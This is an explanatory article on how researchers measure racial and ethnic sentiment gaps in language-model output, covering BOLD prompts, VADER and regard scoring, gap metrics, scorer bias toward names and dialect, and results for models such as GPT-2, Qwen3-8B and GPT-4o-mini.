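# Racial and ethnic gaps in the sentiment of language-model text, and what debiasing does to them

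## What is compared, and how a prompt signals race or ethnicity

A racial or ethnic sentiment gap is a difference in the average emotional tone of the text that a language model writes about, or for, people of different groups. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Given an opening, or prompt, such as "The woman worked as", it adds one likely next word after another until it has a sentence or a page. The added text is the continuation. The program usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt yields different continuations on different runs. Chat assistants work the same way, though their developers have trained them further to answer requests.

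*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) printed examples from OpenAI's early model GPT-2 in which "the Black man" had been a pimp for 15 years, while "the White man" had been a police officer, a judge and president of the United States. Single examples like these prove little, because another run might have gone the other way and anyone who looks for a bad example will find one. Researchers therefore collect hundreds or thousands of continuations per group, have a second program score the tone of each, and compare the group averages. They use tone because a free continuation has no correct answer to mark it against, but any text can be given a sentiment score, a number from -1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Other scores rate how activated the language is, or how much anger or joy it carries.

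For their 2019 study, Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings by hand, five about respect ("was known for") and five about work ("had a job as"). They combined each with six terms (woman, man, Black person, White person, gay person and straight person) to make 60 prompts. Dhamala, Sun and colleagues (2021) instead took 23,679 openings from Wikipedia for *BOLD* (Bias in Open-ended Language Generation Dataset), which covers race, profession, gender, religion and politics. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used BOLD's four racial groups to test Mistral, Llama and Qwen models.

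### Tone level and gap

The tone level is how positive the text is on average, for one group or for all groups together. The gap is the difference between two groups' averages. With more than two groups, one can average the absolute differences between every pair. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) calls this average pairwise gap the Between-Group Sentiment Gap.

Suppose a model's continuations about groups A, B and C have average sentiment scores of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. The three pairs differ by 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, so the average pairwise gap is 0.20. If a change to the model raises every score by 0.20, the text becomes much more positive about all three groups, but the gaps between them stay the same.

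| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Tone level, all groups | Average pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Every score rises by 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Every score falls by 0.30 | -0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Groups move together | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Only the last row is a reduction in the difference between groups, and there the tone level has not moved at all.

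Published evaluations do mix these up, or report one where a reader might expect the other. *MASCRDM* (2026), which presents a system for reducing compliance risks in model training, treats a BOLD group's score as better the closer it is to zero. The third row of the table is a clear improvement by that criterion, because the average distance from zero drops from 0.30 to 0.10, but group C still scores 0.30 above group A. Inspect Evals' *BOLD*, a maintained version of the test in a public collection of model evaluations, gives a single sentiment figure for the whole race domain, which was 0.822 for GPT-4o-mini in a July 2025 run. That figure is a tone level, which could come from four identical group averages or four very unequal ones.

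The average pairwise gap uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show which groups scored higher. Swapping two groups' scores leaves it unchanged. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* instead reports each group's signed difference from European Americans, which shows direction but makes one group the reference for the rest. The pairwise average also gives every group equal weight, regardless of how many prompts each group has. With four groups, each group appears in three of the six pairs, so noise in the smallest group's average can affect half of the comparisons.

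### Five ways to signal a group

A prompt used to measure a gap has to indicate a racial or ethnic group and which person belongs to it. In BOLD and in Sheng and colleagues' templates, the group member is the person the text describes. In other experiments, it is the user who types the request, and the test is whether the model answers some users differently. A persona, which is an instruction to answer as a person with stated traits or a stated identity, assigns the identity to the model. A model could describe all groups alike and still treat its users differently, so results from these set-ups are not interchangeable, even when all of them are called racial bias.

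BOLD signals race or ethnicity by prompting with a sentence opening about **a named real person**. The openings are natural and resemble text the model would encounter in an encyclopedia, but much more than the group varies between them. The person's occupation and era, the event described and what the training text contained about the person all differ too. An opening about a boxer's assault conviction will probably draw a darker continuation than one about a children's author, whatever the ancestry of either. If one group's Wikipedia sentences include more of the first kind, a gap appears that isn't caused by how the model treats race.

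Some studies signal race or ethnicity with **an explicit identity term** and change only that word or phrase between prompts, as Sheng and colleagues did. Any difference between groups then comes from the term or from chance. Adding a prompt with no label shows whether each label goes with a more positive or negative tone than no label at all, which a ranking of the groups can't show. *From Minds to Models* (2026) scored the sentiment of 378 responses from three GPT models under eight racial labels and a no-label control. The control averaged 0.35. Six labels scored higher, with European the highest at 0.60, while Indigenous Australian (0.28) and Middle Eastern (0.27) scored lower.

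The objection to explicit terms is that people seldom use them. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, call the technique "explicit identity prompting" and argue that it misses bias that appears in everyday situations where nobody mentions race. They instead left identity out of the prompt, asking five models for 500,000 short stories about students, workers, friends and couples, and inferred race from the names the models gave the characters. Between 71.0% and 84.1% of the characters were White, depending on the model and the topic. This design can show that a group is missing from the stories, which no prompt that names the group can do. But it gives researchers less control, because the model determines both who appears and what happens to them.

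A prompt can signal race or ethnicity through **a typical first name**, with the rest of the request unchanged. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used three name lists, taking from each the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. It inserted each name as a line of stored memory about the user, for example that the user's name is Tyrone. But a name also hints at social class, and its racial associations depend on the place. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), which used first names and dialect, cautions that its cues are specific to the United States.

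A prompt can signal race or ethnicity through **dialect**, for example when the user writes in African American Vernacular English and never mentions race. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) took 2,219 BOLD prompts and varied only the instruction before each one. In one version, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In another, the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. The African American English instruction opens with "Yo" and asks for help, while the plain control only requests a one-sentence response, so some of any difference may be a reaction to informality. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that their synthetic phrasings may not match the way native speakers write, and they limit their claims to how models respond to dialect cues.

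A study can assign the model a persona while leaving the prompt about the group unchanged. If the persona has a race, the model writes in that character's voice, and a darker tone may reflect what the model associates with such a speaker rather than with the people described. Other personas don't signal a group. *The Illusion of Debiasing* uses personality traits, such as low agreeableness, and tests how they affect gaps that the prompts already produce.

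### Whether the choice of signal changes the answer

How a prompt signalled race mattered more than which race it signalled in a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which affects how to read every result that rests on one kind of cue. They ran 14.8 million prompts through LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, asking for medical, salary and legal advice in cases where the user's race should make no difference. The prompts signalled Black and White users by name, dialect, explicit label or a pasted-in history of earlier conversations. For each prompt, they measured how far the cue moved the answer from the one given with no cue, then correlated these shifts. Black and White versions of the same cue moved the answers almost identically (a correlation of about 0.98), while the shifts from different cues for the same group were much less correlated (about 0.66).

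The direction of the gap also varied with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. If the direction found with most cues is treated as correct, a study using a single cue would have got it wrong about a third of the time.

Part of the explanation is that the models rarely infer race from many of the cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" in more than 99% of cases when given an explicit label. They did so in 14.5% and 9.7% of cases, respectively, when given dialect, and in 4.7% to 35.6% when given names, depending on the model and the name list. OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than any other model's, so it must have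 been responding to the wording itself. These experiments measured yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts, so the figures do not carry over to sentiment. Sentiment comparisons very likely have the same problem, though, since there is no obvious reason for tone to be less sensitive to wording than a yes-or-no answer.

Researchers also disagree about whether naming a group or dialect openly hides bias or brings it out. Hofmann and colleagues, whose work on dialect Haq and Saldías summarise, found that models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans and negative ones when it only used their dialect. The usual explanation is that safety training made the models less likely to express negative stereotypes when the group is named. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found instead that stating the dialect openly strengthened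 the bias against tweets in African American English, across all the models and traits it tested. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of a Dutch urban youth variety, also found more bias with explicit labels, which raised a stereotype score with a maximum of 1 by 0.36. These studies differ in models, tasks and language, and none of them scored the sentiment of continuations, so it is safest not to assume which kind of cue will give the larger gap.

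### How BOLD's race prompts came about

To build BOLD, Dhamala and colleagues took sentences about people on Wikipedia's lists of notable Americans by ancestry and cut each one off after six to nine words for the model to complete. A typical opening is "Paul Sand is an American actor and".

Before scoring, they replaced the person's name with the word "Person" so that the name itself could not affect the score. This is a sensible precaution because a scoring program can have its own biases, but it removes only the name. One of the sample texts in their instructions to human raters reads "Person is a South African-born New York actor and rapper", which still includes a birthplace that could affect the score.

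The group label comes from the list, and the opening doesn't have to mention ancestry. Often the model can connect the sentence with a group only through the person's name or what its training text contained about them. This is easy for a famous musician, but the model may not make the connection for an obscure state legislator, in which case the prompt tests very little about race.

The groups differ enormously in size.

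| Group | Wikipedia source | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | Five lists: English, Italian, Irish, German and Polish descent | 4,839 | 63.2% |
| African American | One list | 1,854 | 24.2% |
| Asian American | One list | 861 | 11.2% |
| Hispanic and Latino American | One list | 103 | 1.3% |

These counts come from the appendix to Dhamala and colleagues' paper. They add up to 7,657, which matches the race domain's total in the dataset's own description file, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it. There are 47 European American prompts for every Hispanic or Latino one, so an average over all race prompts, like the one from Inspect Evals, is mostly an average over European American prompts. The Hispanic and Latino figure is based on so few sentences that a handful of unusual biographies could shift it.

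### Who the four labels leave out

BOLD has no label for people of mixed descent or for Black Latinos, who could belong on two of the source lists. Official statistics in the United States have had the same difficulty. From 1977, federal surveys recorded Hispanic or Latino origin separately from race, but in March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget announced a single question that lists it alongside the racial categories. UCLA's *Latino is Not a Race* (2024) argues that failing to define race and ethnicity separately has led to undercounts of Black Latinos. BOLD's four parallel labels have the same weakness as the new federal question, because they also list ethnicity alongside race.

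Shieh and colleagues used seven categories based on the current federal classification, three of which have no counterpart in BOLD: American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African. BOLD's labels are also broad. Surveys reviewed in KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* show that Hispanic Americans tend to prefer a country-of-origin term such as Mexican or Cuban to "Hispanic" or "Latino", and an average over the whole group could hide opposite results for Mexican and Cuban Americans. Everyone in the dataset has a Wikipedia article, so BOLD tests how models write about public figures more than how they write about ordinary people.

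All four groups in BOLD are American. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages, and found that harmful stereotypes changed with the language of the prompt and were about groups that are salient where people speak that language. A model with no gap on BOLD's 7,657 prompts could still write harshly about a minority in the Netherlands or Singapore.

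## How text becomes sentiment, arousal and emotion scores

The gap between two groups is the difference between their average scores, so it depends on the program that assigns the scores. Here is an invented text in the style of BOLD, with the person's name masked: "In 1961, Person was beaten for teaching her neighbours." A human reader sees that something bad happened and that the woman did nothing to deserve it. The usual scoring programs detect the bad event, but most have no way to represent that she didn't deserve it. The word ratings in the worked examples below are also invented, using round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

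### Sentiment from a word list

Both *BOLD* and *The Illusion of Debiasing* score sentiment with a program called VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner). Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, combined a list of words that people had rated from -4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive) with five rules of grammar and punctuation. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen a rating. Degree words strengthen it ("extremely") or weaken it ("slightly"), a negation shortly before the word reverses it, and "but" gives more weight to whatever follows. The program adds up the adjusted ratings to get a sum S and converts this into a score between -1 and +1:

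score = S / √(S² + 15)

If "beaten" has a rating of -2 and no other word in the example is on the list, S is -2 and the score is -2/√19, or -0.46. *BOLD* counts a text as positive if it scores 0.5 or above and negative if it scores -0.5 or below. Dhamala and colleagues chose these cut-offs using some texts whose sentiment they already knew. The example therefore counts as neutral, even though it reports a beating, but an exclamation mark at the end would lower its score to -0.51 and make it count as negative.

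VADER's documentation describes the tool as "specifically attuned to sentiments expressed in social media". Encyclopedia-style sentences contain few exclamation marks or words in capitals, so several of VADER's rules rarely apply to them and the score is close to a plain sum of word ratings. A word list also can't distinguish a person from the subject they work on, so a sentence about a cancer researcher can score as negative because of the word "cancer". This is a problem when the groups being compared contain different mixes of occupations, as BOLD's do.

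Converting S to a score squeezes large sums together, which matters for debiasing. Suppose typical texts about group A have a sum of 1 and typical texts about group B have a sum of 3. Their scores are 0.25 and 0.61, a gap of 0.36. If a change to the model adds the same amount of praise to both, raising each sum by 6, the scores become 0.88 and 0.92. The gap falls to 0.04, although the sums still differ by 2. Longer texts have a similar effect, since they usually contain more rated words. Chat models tend to write at length and in a positive tone, so when a gap shrinks while the tone level rises towards +1, some of the shrinkage may come from the formula.

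Toxicity is harder to compare than sentiment because language models produce very little toxic text. Even with the older models in *BOLD*, from 2018 and 2019, under 0.5% of the texts counted as toxic. *The Illusion of Debiasing* reports that Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, flagged almost nothing in the output of three more recent models. Perspective is also due to be deprecated at the end of 2026, which would make results based on it hard to reproduce.

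### Word ratings for valence, arousal, dominance and five emotions

A sentiment score puts fear, grief and disgust at the same end of one scale. To separate them, *BOLD*, by Dhamala and colleagues, also uses psychological ratings of each word on eight measures. Three of these are valence (how pleasant the word is), arousal (how much activation it conveys) and dominance (how much control it conveys). They are rated from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral. The other five are joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, rated from 1 to 5, where 1 is neutral. *BOLD* rescales the first three to run from -1 to +1 and the five emotions to run from 0 to 1. An arousal rating of 7 therefore becomes 0.5, as does an anger rating of 3.

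Psychologists have rated only part of the vocabulary. For other words, Dhamala and colleagues use a neural network that predicts the ratings from a word vector, a list of numbers summarising which other words a word tends to appear with. The network supplies the missing ratings, but it can also carry over associations from the text used to build the vectors. If a word appears mostly in crime reports, the network may give it an unpleasant rating that few human raters would choose.

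The next step combines the word ratings into one score for the text. After leaving out pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and other words that carry no emotion, Dhamala and colleagues calculate

text score = Σ sgn(w)·w² / Σ |w|

where w is the rescaled rating of each remaining word and sgn(w) is +1 or -1 according to its sign. This is a weighted average in which the weight of each word is the size of its own rating.

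Suppose the arousal ratings in the example are 0.8 for "beaten", 0.1 for "teaching" and -0.2 for "neighbours". The numerator is 0.64 + 0.01 - 0.04 = 0.61 and the denominator is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the text scores 0.55. The plain mean of the three ratings is 0.23. Adding ten words with a rating of zero would lower the plain mean to 0.05 but leave the weighted score at 0.55.

The formula is useful because most words in an ordinary sentence are close to neutral and would otherwise outweigh the rest. But it also makes the score depend heavily on single words. If the model had written a milder word, with an arousal of 0.4, in place of "beaten", the score would have dropped from 0.55 to 0.19. A few intense words in a few texts can therefore produce a difference between two groups.

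The weighting also pulls valence towards the strongest word. With ratings of -0.7 for "beaten", 0.4 for "teaching" and 0.3 for "neighbours", the plain mean is zero and the weighted score is -0.17. Ratings for the five emotions are never negative, so they can't cancel out, and the weighted score is never below the plain mean. Fear ratings of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 give a score of 0.43 against a mean of 0.20. The formula has no rule for negation, so "She was not afraid" gets its fear score from "afraid", whereas VADER would at least reverse the word's sentiment.

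*MASCRDM* still used this formula in September 2026, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to keep it from being zero.

### Why low arousal is not negative sentiment

A negative arousal score means that the words are calmer than the midpoint of the scale. It doesn't mean that they are unpleasant, as a negative sentiment or valence score would, though all three scales run from -1 to +1. "Peaceful" is pleasant and low in arousal, "ecstatic" is pleasant and high, "furious" is unpleasant and high, and "gloomy" is unpleasant and fairly low.

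In *MASCRDM*, a Qwen model trained with the system wrote calm, pleasant continuations about Buddhism, averaging -0.30 for arousal and +0.37 for valence. Its continuations about fascism had higher arousal (+0.08) and much lower valence (+0.13). The paper treats scores closer to zero as better, so it would count more agitated writing about Buddhism as an improvement. The baseline Qwen model's European American averages were -0.07 for arousal and +0.16 for sentiment, neither a sign of hostility.

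In the same baseline row, the texts have a valence of +0.38, more than twice their sentiment score. Valence and sentiment both describe how pleasant a text is, but their scorers use different word lists and arithmetic. A gap of 0.05 in valence is therefore not comparable to a gap of 0.05 in sentiment, and averaging the two would not be meaningful.

### Regard

None of these scores records whom the unpleasant words are about. The beating lowers the example's sentiment and valence, but a reader would probably think well of the woman and badly of the people who attacked her. Much writing about racial injustice likewise describes harm done to people the reader sympathizes with. A model that mentions slavery, lynching or segregation more often when it writes about African Americans will get lower sentiment scores for them, even if it always portrays them with respect.

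Sheng and colleagues defined regard to deal with this problem. It measures how favourably a text portrays the group or person it is about, so the example would be negative in sentiment and positive in regard. A text can also be positive in sentiment and negative in regard. "Person was happy to leave the difficult work to cleverer people" contains the positive words "happy" and "cleverer" but belittles its subject.

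A word list can't make this distinction, so Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier. According to *BOLD*, people labelled GPT-2's completions of a fixed set of templates, and the language model BERT learned to predict their labels. The templates mentioned women and men, gay and straight people, and Black and White people. Among BOLD's racial groups, Dhamala and colleagues therefore calculated regard for African Americans and European Americans, but not for Asian Americans or Hispanic and Latino Americans.

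Regard is much closer than sentiment to what most people mean by a biased description. But the regard classifier was trained on short sentences from an early model, many of them crude, which are very different from the long, polite paragraphs a current chat model writes. Dhamala and colleagues compared three of their other automatic measures with human judgements, but did not do this for regard.

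### From scores to gaps

Once every text has a score, each group has an average, and several numbers can describe how far the averages lie apart.

- The pairwise difference is one group's average minus another's, including the sign.
- The range is the highest group average minus the lowest.
- For K groups with averages μ, the average pairwise gap is 2/(K(K-1)) × Σ |μᵢ - μⱼ|, where the sum includes each pair once.
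- The change in gap is the average pairwise gap after an intervention minus the gap before it. *The Illusion of Debiasing* calls this the Amplification Gap. A negative value means that the groups moved closer together.

Here is an example with four groups in which these measures disagree.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Group B | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
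| Group C | 0.25 | 0.55 | +0.30 |
| Group D | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Tone level, all groups | 0.25 | 0.425 | +0.175 |
| Pairwise difference, A minus D | -0.30 | -0.25 | +0.05 |
| Range | 0.30 | 0.25 | -0.05 |
| Average pairwise gap | 0.15 | 0.167 | +0.017 |

Before the intervention, the six absolute differences are 0.15, 0.15, 0.30, 0, 0.15 and 0.15, which average 0.15. Afterwards, two are zero and the other four are 0.25, so the average rises to 0.167. The range shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25, but the average pairwise gap grows because the groups now form two clusters. Reporting only the range would therefore make the intervention look like debiasing.

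With four groups, the average pairwise gap is always between half and two thirds of the range, so a reader can roughly convert one to the other. With two groups, they are equal.

*BOLD* instead compares the share of each group's texts that pass the cut-offs at 0.5 and -0.5. Shares and averages can lead to different conclusions. If every text about one group scores 0, while half the texts about another score 0.6 and half score -0.6, the averages are equal but the second group has far more negative texts. If all the scores for one group are 0.49 and all the scores for the other are 0.51, the averages hardly differ, but only the second group's texts count as positive. Shares are better at detecting a small number of very negative texts, which are arguably the more worrying failure.

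### How often VADER is wrong

Hutto and Gilbert found that VADER agreed with the consensus ratings of tweets better than individual human raters did, with an F1 score of 0.96 compared with 0.84. The F1 score combines the share of texts in a class that a method finds with the share of texts it puts in that class that belong there.

VADER did much worse on language-model text. For *BOLD*, crowd workers labelled 1,960 texts as positive, neutral or negative, with at least three people per text. The rank correlation between their labels and VADER's was 0.52. VADER identified 53% of the texts that people labelled negative, and people agreed with 46% of its negative labels.

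Dhamala and colleagues regard the match as good enough, with an overall accuracy of 81%. But their figures imply that people labelled about three quarters of the texts neutral and only about one in twenty negative, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right about 75% of the time.

How much these errors affect a measured gap depends on whether they fall evenly on the groups. If VADER makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates for every group, they shrink a real gap but don't create a false one. At the error rates in *BOLD*, if 10% of the texts about one group and 6% of the texts about another were truly negative, VADER would label about 8.3% and 6.3% as negative, cutting the gap in half.

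Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous, because they can create a false gap or hide a real one. The crowd workers' ratings can't show whether VADER's errors differ by race, because every text they rated for sentiment came from BOLD's gender prompts, which are about American actors and actresses.

### Scorers that react to names

The largest direct test of racial bias in sentiment scorers is *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). Its test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, has 8,640 short sentences, such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking", generated from eleven templates. For race, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared sentences that differed only in the first name, using 20 names common among African Americans and 20 common among European Americans. Fifty teams in a competition on scoring tweets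 ran their systems on the sentences without knowing their purpose, which produced 219 sets of scores from 0 to 1.

An unbiased scorer should give the same score whichever name appears. Very few did.

| Score | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
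| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Valence | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems gave a sentence higher scores for anger, fear and sadness when it contained an African American name, and a higher score for joy when it contained a European American one. The average differences were small. Those that were significant were no more than 3% of the scale for gender and typically about 1% for race. The largest difference for any one pair of sentences was 34%, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad report with their gender results. Race had less effect on individual pairs. On valence, each system's differences spanned at most 15% of the scale.

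A 1% bias amounts to about 0.02 on a scale from -1 to +1. For the baseline Qwen model in *MASCRDM*, the average sentiment scores of the four racial groups range from 0.16 to 0.26, so this bias could account for about a fifth of that range. Masking names before scoring prevents it, and VADER shouldn't react to most names because it ignores words that aren't on its list. The risk is greater with trained scorers, particularly in studies that signal race through names and leave them in the text.

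A simple baseline system, trained only on the competition's own tweets, had a very slight bias in the opposite direction, with higher valence for African American names. This suggests that many of the other systems picked up their bias from additional resources such as word vectors, although Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not have enough information about the systems to test this. They also found that most systems without a significant difference were poor at scoring tweets.

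### Scorers that react to dialect

Dialect can change a text's score even when names are masked. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested three sentiment scorers and three toxicity scorers on tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews, using a dictionary of African American English to count expressions from the dialect. One example compares "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you". The toxicity score from Detoxify, a trained classifier, rises from 0.03 to 0.76, while the negative score from VADER, a sentiment scorer, is zero for both.

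After controlling for swearing, grammar and other linguistic features, Resende and colleagues found that Twitter and YouTube text with more African American English expressions had more negative VADER scores. On Twitter, the effect was less than half as large as it was for Perspective. In the interviews, there was no significant effect on VADER scores, but Flair, a trained sentiment scorer, rated sentences with more of these expressions as markedly more negative.

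They also searched for pairs of sentences with similar meanings that a scorer had rated at opposite extremes. Among 243 such pairs from the interviews, the sentence rated more negative or toxic contained more African American English expressions in 77% of cases and fewer in 12%. For 568 pairs from YouTube, the figures were 48% and 37%. These counts pool all six scorers, and the threshold for similar meaning was fairly loose, so some pairs probably differed in content.

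Resende and colleagues conclude that word lists tend to be less biased than trained models. Their results support this, but part of the reason is that the lists don't cover the dialect. A word whose spelling is not in VADER's list adds nothing to the sum, whether it is a happy word or an insult. If ordinary continuations have a positive tone, text in dialect will therefore score closer to zero and look less positive, even if it contains no negative words. Their analysis would not show this effect because it used the share of negative words in VADER's output, not the combined score from -1 to +1 that studies of BOLD use.

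Dialect probably has little effect on BOLD, because the openings come from Wikipedia and the continuations mostly imitate its style. It is a serious concern when the user writes in African American English or a persona leads the model to do so. A gap in scores may then partly reflect how the scorer handles the dialect's spelling and grammar.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use a language model to rate the text. A capable model can interpret negation and irony, and recognise that "beaten for teaching her neighbours" is a sympathetic description. It could also rate regard for any group, including those missing from the 2019 classifier's training data.

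A language model used as a rater learned from the same kind of text as the models it rates, so it may share their associations. If both link a group with crime, the rater may not flag a continuation that makes the same link. The 2026 study of racial stereotypes in text annotation, which used first names and dialect as cues, shows that the labels a model assigns can depend on race. The instructions also affect the ratings. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) found that emotion ratings usually shifted when the model was told to answer as a person of a stated gender, age or race.

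Model judges and word lists can also give quite different scores to the same text. *The Illusion of Debiasing* found a correlation of 0.45 across items between VADER and a model judge, so the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation. Their group averages may still be similar, since errors on single texts tend to cancel out over thousands of texts. A gap that appears with both methods is more credible than a gap that appears with only one, because a word list and a language model are unlikely to make the same errors.

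## Gaps in the text that models write

### The 2021 results

Dhamala and colleagues published the first results for BOLD's four racial groups along with the dataset. They gave the prompts to three language models of the time. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, and CTRL imitates a particular kind of text when given a control code. They tested five model settings in total because they ran CTRL with three codes, one for Wikipedia and two for Reddit forums where people post opinions or passing thoughts.

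*BOLD* reports sentiment and toxicity by race as one share per group. The counts in this table are calculated from those shares and the number of prompts.

| Group | Texts | Negative texts | Negative share | Toxic texts | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 11,124 | 907 | 8.15% | 33 | 0.30% |
| European American | 29,034 | 2,173 | 7.48% | 56 | 0.19% |
| Hispanic and Latino American | 618 | 43 | 6.96% | 1 | 0.16% |
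| Asian American | 5,166 | 254 | 4.92% | 4 | 0.08% |

The shares match whole numbers of texts only if each prompt counts six times, once for each model setting and once for the original Wikipedia sentence. So human editors wrote one text in six, and the figures do not describe any single model. African American prompts had the largest share of negative texts, about two thirds higher than the Asian American share but only 0.67 percentage points above the European American share. The toxicity figure for Hispanic and Latino Americans comes from a single text.

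For regard, Dhamala and colleagues give each source separately, though only for African and European Americans.

| Source | Positive, African American | Positive, European American | Negative, African American | Negative, European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 25.4% | 26.4% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| BERT | 21.1% | 21.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-2 | 17.1% | 18.3% | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 21.8% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
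| CTRL, opinions code | 12.0% | 12.1% | 34.1% | 33.2% |
| CTRL, thoughts code | 10.5% | 10.5% | 32.0% | 31.8% |

Negative regard is more common for African Americans in five of the six rows. Dhamala and colleagues interpret this, together with the sentiment and toxicity shares, as a consistent bias against African Americans. The direction is fairly consistent, but the differences are tiny. The largest gap in negative regard, 1.3 points, is in Wikipedia's own sentences, while the gap in the models' text ranges from -0.1 to 0.9 points. Positive minus negative regard is also lower for African Americans, by 2.3 points in Wikipedia and by 0.1 to 1.5 points in the models' text.

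The level of negative regard changed much more than the gap between the two groups. For both groups, GPT-2 wrote more than twice as many texts with negative regard as Wikipedia's editors did. *BOLD* states in its abstract that most of the models show a larger social bias than Wikipedia in every domain. For race and regard, that is true of how negatively the models wrote about people, but not of the difference between the two groups.

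### Similar differences in training text

Models learn from text that people wrote, so one would expect them to pick up some of these differences from it. In 2020, Gao, Biderman and colleagues looked for such differences in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They averaged the sentiment of words near phrases such as "black man" or "white woman" and found the lowest average for Black people. In 2022, Smith, Patwary and colleagues found a similar pattern in the output of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA whose training data drew heavily on The Pile. Words that occurred with mentions of Black people were more often negative and less often positive than those that occurred with mentions of other groups.

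This fits the idea that the model inherited the association, but a match between a corpus and one model can't show that the corpus caused it. Comparing models trained on different corpora is more informative. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) made this comparison by measuring how far each model's completions moved from the sentiment of the original Wikipedia text. Models trained on the HC4 corpus generally wrote more neutral completions than that baseline, particularly for European Americans. Models trained on general text mostly kept or increased the high positive share for Asian Americans. The choice of training text therefore shifted sentiment by different amounts for different groups, which can change the gap between them.

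### Recent models before debiasing

*MASCRDM* gives average scores for a Qwen3-8B model before its debiasing methods are applied.

| Group | Sentiment | Fear | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | +0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Hispanic and Latino American | +0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| African American | +0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| European American | +0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

All four average sentiment scores are mildly positive. The highest and lowest are 0.10 apart, and the average pairwise gap is about 0.05. European Americans, who are the reference group in most studies of bias, have the lowest average.

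The emotion scores hardly differ. Fear and disgust each vary by 0.01 across the four groups, and because the paper rounds to two decimals, the true differences could be close to zero or close to 0.02. Joy is 0.23 for Asian Americans and 0.22 for European Americans, while anger and sadness are 0.14 for both. But these scores have a narrow range in practice, so a difference of 0.01 is not quite as negligible as it looks. The same model's continuations about fascism score only 0.20 for fear, and those about Buddhism score 0.14.

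Valence was +0.45 for Asian Americans and +0.38 for European Americans, which agrees with the difference in sentiment. The differences in arousal (-0.04 and -0.07) and dominance (+0.33 and +0.30) were smaller. The Asian American texts were thus slightly more pleasant, less calm and more suggestive of control, with almost no difference in any single emotion.

The tables in *MASCRDM* label the "before" model as the base model, but it is a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had already trained further on about 52,000 general instructions and all the stereotype examples from StereoSet, a bias test. They did this to simulate a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing bias. The racial gaps in sentiment are small even after this training. Without scores for the original Qwen3-8B, there is no way to tell whether the training widened the gaps, narrowed them or had no effect.

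*The Illusion of Debiasing* measured three chat models that were given no persona and found larger gaps. It reports the average pairwise gap for four of BOLD's domains.

| Model | Race | Gender | Religion | Political ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.076 | 0.178 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.119 | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.066 | 0.189 | 0.159 | 0.148 |

With four groups, an average pairwise gap of 0.152 means that the highest and lowest groups are between 0.23 and 0.30 apart. The distance is between 0.18 and 0.24 for Llama, and between 0.10 and 0.13 for DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini's racial gap is nearly as large as its gap between political ideologies, which include fascism. I would not have predicted this from its racial bias score of zero on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. Doing well on a test with an obvious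 right answer evidently doesn't guarantee equal tone in free text.

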